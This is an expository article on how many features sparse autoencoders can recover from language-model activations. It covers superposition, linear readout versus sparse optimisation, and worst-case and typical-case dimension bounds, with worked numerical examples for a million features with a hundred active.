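# How many features sparse autoencoders can recover from neural network activations

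## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rebuilds the internal activity of another network as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs mainly on language models, hoping that each learned direction will match one property of the text that a person can recognise, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a trained network runs by studying its parts. Ready-made SAEs now exist for many models. Gemma Scope 2, an open collection described in the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers cannot tell from such a collection how many features a network has, or how many of them the SAEs have found.

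### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually study the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds its output to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

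A feature is a property of the input that has a value on every input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat it as a function from texts to numbers, so "is a question" is a feature whether or not any model represents it. Many features take only the values 0 and 1. A feature is active on an input when its value is not zero. Narrower definitions have been hard to make precise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered limiting the word to properties that people understand, but objected that a network may well use properties that people do not understand. They leaned towards defining features as properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and conceded that this definition was slightly circular.

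Most work on SAEs assumes that each feature has a direction, and that the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

x = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₘaₘ

Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of directions that each represent a concept. For example, the activation at the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Sparse but Wrong*). Older evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The hypothesis is only an approximation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two exceptions, quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up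 several dimensions.

Garg and colleagues distinguish how features are encoded in an activation from how they can be read out. A feature is linearly accessible if one fixed weighted sum of the activation's coordinates gives its value on every input, to within an error ε. Researchers look for such a sum by training a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression that learns from labelled examples to predict a named property. The weights need not point along the feature's own direction. For example, suppose "cat" and "happy" have directions in a plane that are not at right angles. Both values can still be recovered exactly if the weights for "cat" are perpendicular to the "happy" direction and the weights for "happy" are perpendicular to the "cat" direction.

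### More features than dimensions

That trick stops working when there are more features than dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if m is larger than d, some directions overlap. Reading feature i along its own direction (of length 1) then gives

aᵢ · x = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ), summed over all j other than i

The sum on the right is the interference, which is the error from other active features with overlapping directions. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions.

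A network can tolerate some interference because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d and because the features of text are sparse. A passage is about few things, so only the k active features out of m contribute to the sum. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

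Overlapping features are not always recoverable, so *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition to also require that a single decoder, a rule that turns activations back into feature values, explain at least 1 − ε of the variance of every feature. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case in full, and the choice of decoder already matters there.

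Take two binary features, independent of each other and each active with probability p, and store both in one dimension as

h = f₁ − f₂

The number h is 1 when only f₁ is active, −1 when only f₂ is, and 0 when neither is. Unfortunately it is also 0 when both are. A simple decoder uses the ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: it estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). These estimates are right in three of the four cases. When both features fire, the decoder reports neither. That happens with probability p², so the mean squared error on each feature is p². Since a binary feature has variance p(1 − p), the share of variance explained is

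R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01, so recovery gets closer to perfect as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder does much worse. Its best estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, which drops to p − ½ when f₂ fires alone, though the right answer is then 0. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation, which is the share of variance that a linear estimate can explain, is exactly ½. This share does not depend on p, so making the features rarer does not help. A straight line cannot stay flat on one side of zero and rise on the other, as the ReLU does. The limit applies to estimating a feature's value, but a classifier can detect whether f₁ is on by using the cut-off h > ½, and it errs only when both features fire.

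Sharing the dimension reduces the total error when the features are rare enough. A network that stored only f₁ and always output 0 for f₂ would have a total error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared code with its ReLU decoder, so sharing is better when p < ½. If the network instead output the more accurate choice of f₂'s average value, sharing would be better only when p < ⅓.

The example assumes independence, but features of real text are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. They found related words stored along similar directions, so that interference from "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". If the values of all m features vary within a subspace of d dimensions, a linear decoder can recover every one of them, however large m is. The one-half limit therefore applies to independent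 features, and bounds that assume independence may be too pessimistic for words that tend to occur together.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The directions in the example were known from the start, but nobody has a list of a language model's features or their directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) looks for a set of directions whose sparse combinations rebuild every activation, an approach that much later work has followed. The older name for this problem is sparse dictionary learning, and the set of directions is called the dictionary.

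An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation x into n numbers called latents, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into an approximate activation x̂. In the plain version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it in slightly different letters,

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E is a matrix of n rows and d columns, D has d rows and n columns, and b and c are learned offsets. The columns of D are the dictionary, and its width n is usually much larger than d. The latent zᵢ fixes how much of column i goes into the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

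‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|)

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the L1 penalty pushes latents towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term refers to features, so a latent may or may not match one.

The L1 penalty also shrinks latents that should stay large. Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty from the loss and using the TopK rule from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses L0, the average number of latents active on one input. L0 need not equal k, the number of features that are really active. Later variants include BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch so that some inputs can use more latents than others, and JumpReLU, which zeroes every latent below a threshold.

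All these encoders work in one pass, with the same weights for every input. Per-sample inference is slower because it solves a separate optimisation problem to find the sparse code for each activation. The amortisation gap is the accuracy a fixed encoder loses by comparison. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classic dictionary learning methods before choosing the SAE. They wanted a method that could train on 8 billion activations, and they worried that a stronger one might find features the model itself cannot access. An SAE encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so it has roughly the power of one of the model's own layers. This is a good reason to use an SAE to find what the next layer can use, but a weaker one if the aim is to find everything the activation holds.

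The ReLU decoder in the two-feature example is also the encoder of a small SAE with d = 1 and n = 2. Its latents are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), and its dictionary elements are +1 and −1. This SAE reconstructs h perfectly on every input, including those where both features are active but both latents are zero. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations perfectly and still be wrong about which features are active.

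### Three ceilings on recovery

If each latent can match at most one feature, n latents recover at most n features. This limit matters in practice, and the actual number is often lower than n because some latents go dead, meaning that they stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, 7% were dead. Duplicate latents and latents that respond to a blend of features lower the number further. A researcher with enough computing power can always raise n. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

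Widening the SAE does not change the limit set by the dimension d and the sparsity k. In the one-dimensional example, "both" and "neither" produce the same activation, so even an SAE with a million latents could not distinguish them. The problem would disappear if d were larger or if the two features were guaranteed never to fire together.

Training may settle on the wrong dictionary even when there are more than enough latents and dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five features along perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions, with two features active on average. An SAE with L0 set to 2 learned all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for four of the features each picked up a component of the fifth, which was correlated with the other four. Blending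 correlated features lowers the reconstruction error when too few latents may fire, so the wrong dictionary had a lower loss than the correct one.

### What "capacity" can mean

Papers on superposition use "capacity" for quite different quantities, and Shi and colleagues list seven of them. The largest figures count how many directions fit into d dimensions with little overlap between any two. That number is exponential in d, but it only accounts for overlap between pairs, and an activation is a sum of several directions. For example, three directions at 120° to each other in a plane are as far apart as three can be, but they add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish all three being equally active from none being active.

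How many feature values a decoder can read from such sums depends on k, ε and the decoder. Garg and colleagues show that d must grow almost as fast as k² for a fixed linear readout to recover every sparse combination, but only in proportion to k, ignoring logarithmic factors, for sparse optimisation.

Reading a feature's value from an activation requires knowing the feature's direction, and an SAE has to learn these directions from activations alone. The number of features it can learn is therefore separate from the number whose values can be read when the directions are known, and good reconstruction doesn't determine it. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation by spreading its latents densely over the whole space. Such an SAE would have no interesting structure.

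*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for certain families of logical tasks, a layer of d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d outputs, far fewer than the exponential number it could represent.

### Stored and computable features

A stored feature is one whose value the model writes into the activation along its own direction. A computable feature has no such direction, but its value can be calculated from the stored features by a specified computation. Suppose a model stores "is in French" as f₁ and "is a question" as f₂, each either 0 or 1. Then ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 for a question in French and 0 for anything else, so a single ReLU unit computes "is a question in French". A thousand stored features form nearly half a million pairs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues,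 2024) proved that one layer can make the ANDs of all pairs linearly accessible at once with far fewer neurons than pairs, provided that few features are active on any input.

Calling a property computable requires specifying which computations are allowed, because without a limit every function of the stored features would count. Even addition can compute a new property. If no text is in both French and German, the sum of those two features gives the value of "is in French or German", so this property needs no direction of its own. This is one reason why a successful linear probe does not by itself prove that a property is stored.

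Whether a feature is stored also depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A layer that computes "is a question in French" can write the result back along a new direction. The feature is then stored, whereas before that layer it could only be computed. In Adler and Shavit's model of a network, the outputs of each round of logic likewise serve as the active features of the next.

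## Dimensions needed to read out every sparse combination of features

Even a decoder that knows the directions of all m features can recover their values only if the dimension d is large enough. The required d depends on the kind of decoder and on k, the maximum number of features active at once. The best-understood guarantees are for the worst case, in which the decoder must succeed on every combination of at most k active features, including combinations that no text would produce.

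### How much overlap is unavoidable

Suppose every feature has a direction of length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap |aᵢ · aⱼ| between any two of them. The Welch bound, which L. R. Welch published in 1974, sets a minimum for μ. Shi and colleagues derive it from a table with m rows and m columns, whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢ · aⱼ. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to m, and so do the table's eigenvalues. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, at most d of the eigenvalues differ from zero. The squares of d numbers with sum m add up to at least m²/d, and in a symmetric table this total equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. The diagonal contributes m, so the other m(m − 1) entries contribute at least m²/d − m. The largest overlap is at least as big as the average, which gives

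μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

When m is much larger than d, the right-hand side is close to 1/√d. Among a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.0156, which corresponds to an angle of about 89°. Even overlaps this small can add up when many features are active. If 100 features are active with value 1, and each overlaps a particular inactive feature by 0.0156 with the same sign, then reading along the inactive feature's direction gives 1.56 instead of 0.

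If all values lie between −1 and 1, the interference is at most kμ, so directions with kμ ≤ ε guarantee an error of at most ε. Shi and colleagues point out that, by the Welch bound, this guarantee requires d to be at least of order k²/ε². With a million features, k = 100 and ε = 0.5, d would have to exceed 38,000. But this is a limit on one method of proof, and decoders may work with fewer dimensions than it requires. Signal processing researchers have long called this problem the "square-root bottleneck". *Recovery of Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (2011) explains that guarantees based only on μ cover at most about √d active features, even for nonlinear decoders.

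### Sparse optimisation

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a sparse list of values from a small number of weighted sums. Each coordinate of an activation x = f₁a₁ + … + fₘaₘ is one such sum of the feature values, with its own weights. When m is larger than d, infinitely many lists of values produce the same x, so the decoder has to look for a sparse one. Among the lists that reproduce x exactly, basis pursuit picks the one with the smallest total |f₁| + … + |fₘ|, which is much easier than searching for the sparsest list directly.

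Garg and colleagues restate the classical result: if d is of order

k log(m/k)

then there are directions for which basis pursuit recovers every list with at most k nonzero values, without any error. "Of order" means up to a constant factor, and all logarithms here are natural.

The directions have to satisfy a condition, which Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain as follows. Suppose two different lists, each with at most k nonzero values, gave the same activation. Their difference g would have at most 2k nonzero values and would give the activation zero. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring that, for every g with at most 2k nonzero values,

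(1 − θ)‖g‖² ≤ ‖g₁a₁ + … + gₘaₘ‖² ≤ (1 + θ)‖g‖²

for some θ below 1. If θ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, then basis pursuit also tolerates noise, in the sense that a small disturbance of x causes only a small error in the values. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites this result from the compressed-sensing literature. Randomly chosen directions have the property with high probability once d is of order k log(m/k). The condition concerns sums of up to 2k directions, whereas μ only measures pairs, and this is how it gets past the square-root bottleneck.

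Far fewer dimensions are enough if the only aim is for every sparse combination to produce a unique activation. Two different sparse lists can never produce the same activation if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, and random directions in 2k dimensions meet this condition with probability 1. So 200 exact numbers are enough to determine which 100 of a million features are active, and their values. But a decoder might have to try every combination to find the answer, and a tiny rounding error could lead it to the wrong one. The extra dimensions from the logarithmic factor make a fast, noise-tolerant algorithm possible.

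Basis pursuit is a form of per-sample inference. A linear probe instead applies the same weights to every activation, and so does each neuron of the model's next layer before its nonlinearity.

### What a linear readout requires

Researchers have often treated linear representation and linear accessibility as the same thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, for instance, wrote in 2022 that linear representation makes features linearly accessible to the next layer. Garg and colleagues treat accessibility as a separate requirement, that each feature i must have a list of weights wᵢ with

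|wᵢ · x − fᵢ| < ε

on every allowed input. They allow every list of values between −1 and 1 in which at most k are nonzero. They then ask for the smallest d in which some choice of directions and weights makes all m features accessible at once.

Garg and colleagues, who presented the work at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, prove nearly matching bounds. A dimension of order k² log m is enough, and a dimension of order

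(k²/log k) log(m/k)

is necessary, where the constant factors depend on ε. In both bounds the number of features can still grow exponentially with d if k stays fixed. The difference from basis pursuit lies in the number of simultaneously active features: doubling k roughly doubles the dimension for sparse optimisation and roughly quadruples it for linear readout. Since the lower bound holds for the best possible arrangement of directions and weights, a network cannot get around it by training.

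### Why order k² log m is enough

The upper bound uses random directions. Each coordinate of each direction is independently +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every direction has length exactly 1. The weights for each feature equal its direction, wᵢ = aᵢ. The only error is then interference, which stays below ε if every overlap is smaller than ε/k.

The overlap of two such directions is the average of d random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of this kind, limits the chance that the overlap reaches μ to 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any of them reaches μ is below m²e^(−dμ²/2). Setting μ = ε/k and allowing a failure chance of δ gives

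d = (2k²/ε²)(2 log m + log(1/δ))

The required dimension d grows with the square of k because, in the worst case, the k contributions to the interference might all have the same sign. Each contribution then has to be smaller than ε/k, and the typical overlap of random directions shrinks only like 1/√d. The required dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of features because the chance of a large overlap falls exponentially with d.

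### Why much less is not enough

For the lower bound it is tempting to argue that many directions in a small space must overlap. This doesn't work, because the weights for a feature need not point along its direction. What matters is how strongly each readout responds to the other features, so Garg and colleagues study the table M whose entry in row i and column j is

Mᵢⱼ = wᵢ · aⱼ

If feature i alone is active with value 1, its readout is Mᵢᵢ, so Mᵢᵢ must lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the error that feature j causes in the readout of feature i. The table M has rank at most d, since all the weights and directions have d coordinates.

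The proof is by contradiction. If d is too small, some row i contains 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of these have the same sign. If k of the corresponding features are active with value 1 and all others are inactive, their contributions to the readout of feature i add up to more than k · ε/k = ε in absolute value, although that readout should be 0.

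To find such a row, Garg and colleagues start from a theorem about tables that are close to the identity. In its basic form, as Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, proves it, take a table with r rows and r columns, with 1 everywhere on the diagonal and entries of absolute value at most η elsewhere. If η is at least 1/√r and less than ½, the rank is at least a constant times

log r / (η² log(1/η))

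The proof extends the eigenvalue argument behind the Welch bound. When η is at most 1/√r, that argument gives a rank of at least r/2 for symmetric tables. When η is larger, Alon raises every entry to a power t, which leaves the diagonal at 1 and shrinks the other entries to at most ηᵗ. For large enough t, the eigenvalue argument applies to the new table, which must therefore have high rank. But raising the entries of a rank-d table to the power t produces a table whose rank is at most the number of ways to choose t items from d + t, so d cannot be very small.

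Applying this theorem to the whole of M would guarantee only one large off-diagonal entry, but the contradiction requires 2k of them in one row. Garg and colleagues therefore rescale the rows so that the diagonal entries are 1, then apply the theorem to every set of r = m/(4k + 1) features. If d is below their bound, each set contains at least one pair i, j for which |Mᵢⱼ| or |Mⱼᵢ| exceeds ε/k.

We can draw a graph with one point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Every set of r points contains a line, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry of M, so the m rows have an average of at least m/(2r) − ½ large entries each, which equals 2k for the chosen r. Some row therefore has at least 2k large entries, which completes the contradiction. The log k in the denominator of the final bound comes from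 the factor log(1/η) in Alon's theorem, because η is about 1/k.

### Storage directions and probe directions

The condition on M allows some odd geometry. Garg and colleagues construct an example from nearly perpendicular directions c₁, …, cₘ and two further directions u and v. They set

aᵢ = cᵢ + s·u and wᵢ = cᵢ + s·v

with the same number s for every feature. If u and v are perpendicular to each other and to all the cᵢ, which costs only two extra dimensions, then wᵢ · aⱼ equals cᵢ · cⱼ, and every readout works exactly as well as it did without the additions. With s = 3, however, the directions of any two features have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do the weights of any two features. A feature's own direction and its own weights have a cosine of only 0.1.

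In an SAE with z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Dz + b, the rows of E correspond to the weights wᵢ and the columns of D to the directions aᵢ. Trained SAEs often have encoder rows that differ from the corresponding decoder columns, and Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which is the feature's true direction. The answer depends on the purpose, since a decoder column estimates the direction along which the model writes the feature, while an encoder row measures the feature's value despite interference from other features. A small cosine between a latent's row and column therefore does not show that the latent has failed, and two nearly parallel decoder columns might belong to separate features that the encoder can distinguish.

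Such arrangements need long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if no direction or weight vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's direction and its weights is at least (1 − ε)/γ². For vectors of length 1 and a small ε, each feature's direction and weights must therefore nearly coincide, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular. Long weights also amplify any noise in the activation. If an SAE's decoder columns have length 1, a latent whose encoder row and decoder column have a cosine of 0.1 needs an encoder row of length about 10 to read its feature at full strength.

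### A million features, a hundred of them active

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the two kinds of decoder at m = 1,000,000 and k = 100. With all constants set to 1, k log(m/k) gives about 920 dimensions for sparse optimisation, and (k²/log k) log(m/k) gives about 20,000 for linear readout. They compare both figures with 4,096, a typical transformer width, which is well above the first and far below the second.

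Neither figure is a proven requirement, because the real constants are not 1. For the upper bound the constants are explicit. The random construction with ε = 0.5 and a failure chance of 0.01 asks for

(2 · 100²/0.5²)(2 log 1,000,000 + log 100) ≈ 2.6 million

dimensions. That is more than the number of features, so it would be better to give each feature a perpendicular direction of its own, which takes one million dimensions and causes no interference at all. With k = 100, the random construction only saves dimensions when there are more than about 2.7 million features. Beyond that point the logarithm makes a big difference, and a trillion features would need about 4.8 million dimensions.

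The lower bound has conditions of its own, which the example fails. Theorem 3 of Garg and colleagues, the lower bound for values between −1 and 1, requires

ε > √5 · k^(3/2)/√m

For this example the right-hand side is 2.24. A readout that always returns 0 is never wrong by more than 1, so no useful lower bound could hold for an ε this large, and the proof requires ε to be below 1. With ε = 0.5, the theorem would apply to 100 active features only if there were more than 20 million features in total, and to a million features only if at most 36 were active. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction unimportant because they have in mind a k of order log m, but the logarithm of a million is about 14 and the example has k = 100.

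Their Theorem 12 covers binary features and requires each weighted sum to exceed a fixed threshold exactly when its feature is active. The theorem is stated for k less than √m, which holds in the example, where k = 100 and √m = 1,000. But as written, the proof works for k = 100 only when there are more than about 4 million features. It applies Alon's theorem to sets of r = m/(4k + 1) features with η = 1/k, and Alon's theorem needs η to be at least 1/√r. In the example, η is 0.01, but r is about 2,490, so η would have to be at least 0.02.

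A more direct calculation fills the gap. Take ε = 0.5 and divide each row of M by its diagonal entry, which is more than 0.5. Since feature values can be negative, one can choose signs that make the errors from any k features add up in the same direction. Any k off-diagonal entries in a row must therefore have absolute values that sum to less than 1. The squares of the 100 largest also sum to less than 1. Every other entry is at most 0.01 in absolute value, so the squares of all the rest, fewer than a million, sum to at most 100. Together with the diagonal entry, the squares in each row add up to less than 102. For any table of rank d, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most d times the sum of all the squared entries, so

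m² ≤ d · 102m

and d must be more than 9,800. A small change to the argument gives about 9,600 for binary features and fixed thresholds. The comparison with a width of 4,096 therefore stands: no choice of directions and weights lets a layer of that width pass the linear test in this example.

The true requirement is also far below 2.6 million dimensions. A better arrangement borrows from Reed–Solomon codes, a family of error-correcting codes. Each feature is assigned a different polynomial of degree at most 2 with coefficients modulo the prime 401. There are 401³ such polynomials, enough for about 64 million features. The 401² = 160,801 coordinates form a square grid, and the direction for polynomial P is 1/√401 at the grid points (t, P(t)) and zero elsewhere. Two different polynomials agree at no more than two values of t, so their directions overlap by at most 2/401. A hundred active features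 then interfere by at most 200/401, just under 0.5. Linear readout in the example therefore needs between 9,800 and 160,801 dimensions.

The same two arguments apply to a layer of 4,096 dimensions with a million features and ε = 0.5. Polynomials of degree at most 3 modulo 61 fit into 3,721 dimensions and allow a linear readout of every combination of up to 10 active features. Such a readout is impossible for 65 or more active features, and the arguments do not settle the cases from 11 to 64. Sparse optimisation is less constrained, since 200 dimensions suffice for uniqueness at k = 100 and the layer has over 20 times as many. Whether basis pursuit would work reliably at that width depends on the constant omitted from the formula k log(m/k).

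### Does the linear limit apply to sparse autoencoders?

An SAE encoder is not linear, so a lower bound for linear readout does not automatically apply to it. Corollary 13 of Garg and colleagues gives a lower bound for any encoder that computes a weighted sum for each feature, adds an offset, and applies an increasing function to each result separately. Such a function cannot change the order of two results. If the output is positive exactly when feature i is active, the weighted sum must therefore be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. A fixed threshold on the sum would then also detect the feature, so Theorem 12 applies.

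The plain ReLU encoder fits this description, and so does JumpReLU, because its thresholds are fixed. These SAEs need about as many dimensions as a linear classifier to detect every combination of k features, even with ideal encoder weights.

The corollary does not cover TopK, because the threshold a latent has to pass depends on all the other latents. The same weighted sum can therefore be kept on one input and set to zero on another. Vompa nevertheless concludes from the result of Garg and colleagues that standard SAEs, including TopK, are confined to linear decoding. But TopK's threshold adapts to each input, so in principle it might cancel interference that raises all the latents together.

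Adapting the threshold does not help much in the worst case. This is true even in the situation that suits TopK best, where exactly k features are active, all with value 1, and the SAE keeps exactly k latents. We can divide the features into m/2 pairs and look at inputs on which exactly one member of a pair is active. TopK has to keep the active member's latent and drop the other, so the active member must have the larger weighted sum, including the offset. The threshold is the same for both latents, so it does not affect which sum is larger. A fixed linear classifier with weights wᵢ − wⱼ therefore has to tell which member of the pair i, j is active, whatever the other k − 1 active features are.

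A successful TopK encoder therefore contains m/2 linear classifiers that work on every such input, and the calculation with squared entries applies to them almost unchanged. Each classifier has a response to the difference between the two directions in each pair. Its response for its own pair must be larger than the sum of its absolute responses for any k − 1 other pairs, or some choice of active features would make it fail. For a million features and k = 100, this requires more than 9,400 dimensions, compared with 9,600 for fixed thresholds, so Vompa's conclusion is right for this worst case. The argument also covers BatchTopK, because its threshold on any one input is also the same for every latent.

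The limit arises because the encoder decides which features are active in a single pass. Basis pursuit avoids it by comparing whole combinations of features that could produce the activation. An encoder can also avoid the limit by making a first estimate, subtracting the activation it predicts, and using the remainder to correct the estimate. Vompa's IHT-SAE adds repeated corrections of this kind to a TopK encoder. A better encoder still needs a good dictionary, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that trained SAEs often learn wrong directions.

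The lower bounds for linear readout come from the worst case, a set of k features whose errors all point the same way and so cannot cancel. They do not measure how often an encoder would meet such a set. One-step thresholding, a signal-processing method closely related to the one-pass encoder, multiplies the measurements by each known direction and keeps the results above a threshold. *Why Gabor Frames?* (2010) analyses it using two measures of overlap, the largest overlap μ and the average coherence. The average coherence adds up each direction's signed overlaps with all the others, takes the largest total in absolute value and divides it by m − 1. Positive and negative overlaps can cancel in that sum, as they can in the interference on an ordinary input. Vompa proves that d of order k log m is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability when the set of active features is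 fixed before the directions are drawn at random.

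## Dimensions needed for typical combinations of features

When 100 active features each overlap an inactive one by 0.0156, the interference reaches 1.56 only if all the contributions have the same sign. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically around √100 · 0.0156, or 0.16. *The Ball and the Box* gives the general rule that a readout of length 1 picks up interference of order √(k/d) when k features are active. An error of 0.16 would rarely matter for a single feature, but a layer with a million features has a million readouts, and a few of them will have unusually large errors.

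### One set of active features

Vompa's theorem says how many dimensions make such bad luck unlikely. The m directions are independent and uniformly random among all vectors of length 1, and each feature's weights equal its direction. At most k features are active, and which ones they are does not depend on the directions. Their values can follow any joint distribution between −1 and 1 that is also independent of the directions. Without noise, all m readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

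d ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2m/δ)

The proof starts with one feature i. The overlap of its direction with a random direction is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its even moments (the averages of its square, its fourth power and so on) are no larger than those of a normal variable with variance 1/d. It follows that for any number λ, the average of e^(λ · overlap) is at most e^(λ²/2d). The overlaps with different active features are independent, so these averages multiply, and for the whole interference the average is at most e^(kλ²/2d). Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then bounds the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction by 2e^(−λε + kλ²/2d). The best choice is λ = dε/k, which gives

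2e^(−dε²/2k)

The chance that any of the m readings fails is at most m times this. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for d gives the theorem.

For typical combinations of features, only the sum of the overlaps has to stay below ε, rather than each overlap below ε/k, so the number of dimensions needed grows with k instead of k². For a million features with 100 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, compared with 2.6 million for the worst-case construction.

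### The price of covering every set

The theorem shows only that a collision is unlikely for a set of features picked before the directions are known. Sets whose interference all points the same way may still exist, and someone who knew the directions could search for one.

The same tail bound can cover every set at once if δ is small enough that the failure probabilities of all the sets add up to a small number. A million features can form about 10⁴⁴² sets of 100. In general, the logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k log(m/k). This replaces log m in the formula, so the required dimension rises from order k log m to order k² log(m/k). The second factor of k in the worst-case bound therefore comes from requiring the bound to hold for every set.

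In the example, about 885,000 dimensions are enough for random directions to cover all the sets and all combinations of signs. That is fewer than the 2.6 million given by bounding each overlap separately, and slightly fewer than the million needed for perpendicular directions. Better arrangements need far fewer. The true worst-case requirement for linear readout is between 9,800 and 160,801 dimensions. The figure of 15,300 for typical inputs falls inside that range, so the bounds do not prove that typical inputs need fewer dimensions in this example.

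δ is a failure rate averaged over random dictionaries and inputs, but a network has only one dictionary. If the overall failure rate is at most 1%, then at most a tenth of dictionaries can fail on more than a tenth of their inputs, because otherwise the overall rate would exceed 1%. The required number of dimensions grows slowly as δ shrinks, since δ appears only inside the logarithm. With about 22,700 dimensions, the overall rate falls to one in a million, so at most one dictionary in a thousand can fail on more than one input in a thousand.

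### Noise

An activation may also contain something other than the listed features. Vompa models this as a noise vector whose coordinates are independent, average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The error in reading feature i is then the interference plus the component of the noise along aᵢ. The proof allots a share α of the permitted error ε to the noise and the rest to interference. If the total error reaches ε, at least one part must have reached its share, so bounding each part separately is enough. The interference bound stays the same except that (1 − α)ε replaces ε. The noise in each coordinate can be at most of order αε/√(log m).

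If the noise is normally distributed and is allotted half of the permitted error and half of the permitted chance of failure, the example requires about 63,000 dimensions. The noise vector can then have a length of about 10, about as long as the sum of the 100 active features.

An equal split between interference and noise requires more dimensions than necessary. The two are independent, so their variances add, and they are rarely both large at once. Bounding their sum directly reduces the requirement to about 31,000 dimensions for noise of the same length. Vompa describes this as borrowing between the two budgets, since a reading with little interference can tolerate more noise.

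### How cautious the guarantee is

Solving the noiseless formula for the number of features gives

m = (δ/2) e^(dε²/2k)

At a width of 4,096, again with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula guarantees about 660 million features when 20 are active, but only about 140 when 50 are active. A layer of that width can store 4,096 features with no interference by giving each its own perpendicular direction, so 140 is not a real limit. With 100 active features, the formula guarantees none. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so a layer that fails it may still be readable.

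The tail bound accounts for little of this caution. Treating the interference as normally distributed instead reduces the requirement for the example with a million features only from 15,300 dimensions to about 13,000. Vompa compared failure rates estimated with this approximation to those in simulations that used known random directions, with up to 4,096 features and up to 512 dimensions. Each setting had 40,000 trials, and the estimates approached the observed rates as failures became rare.

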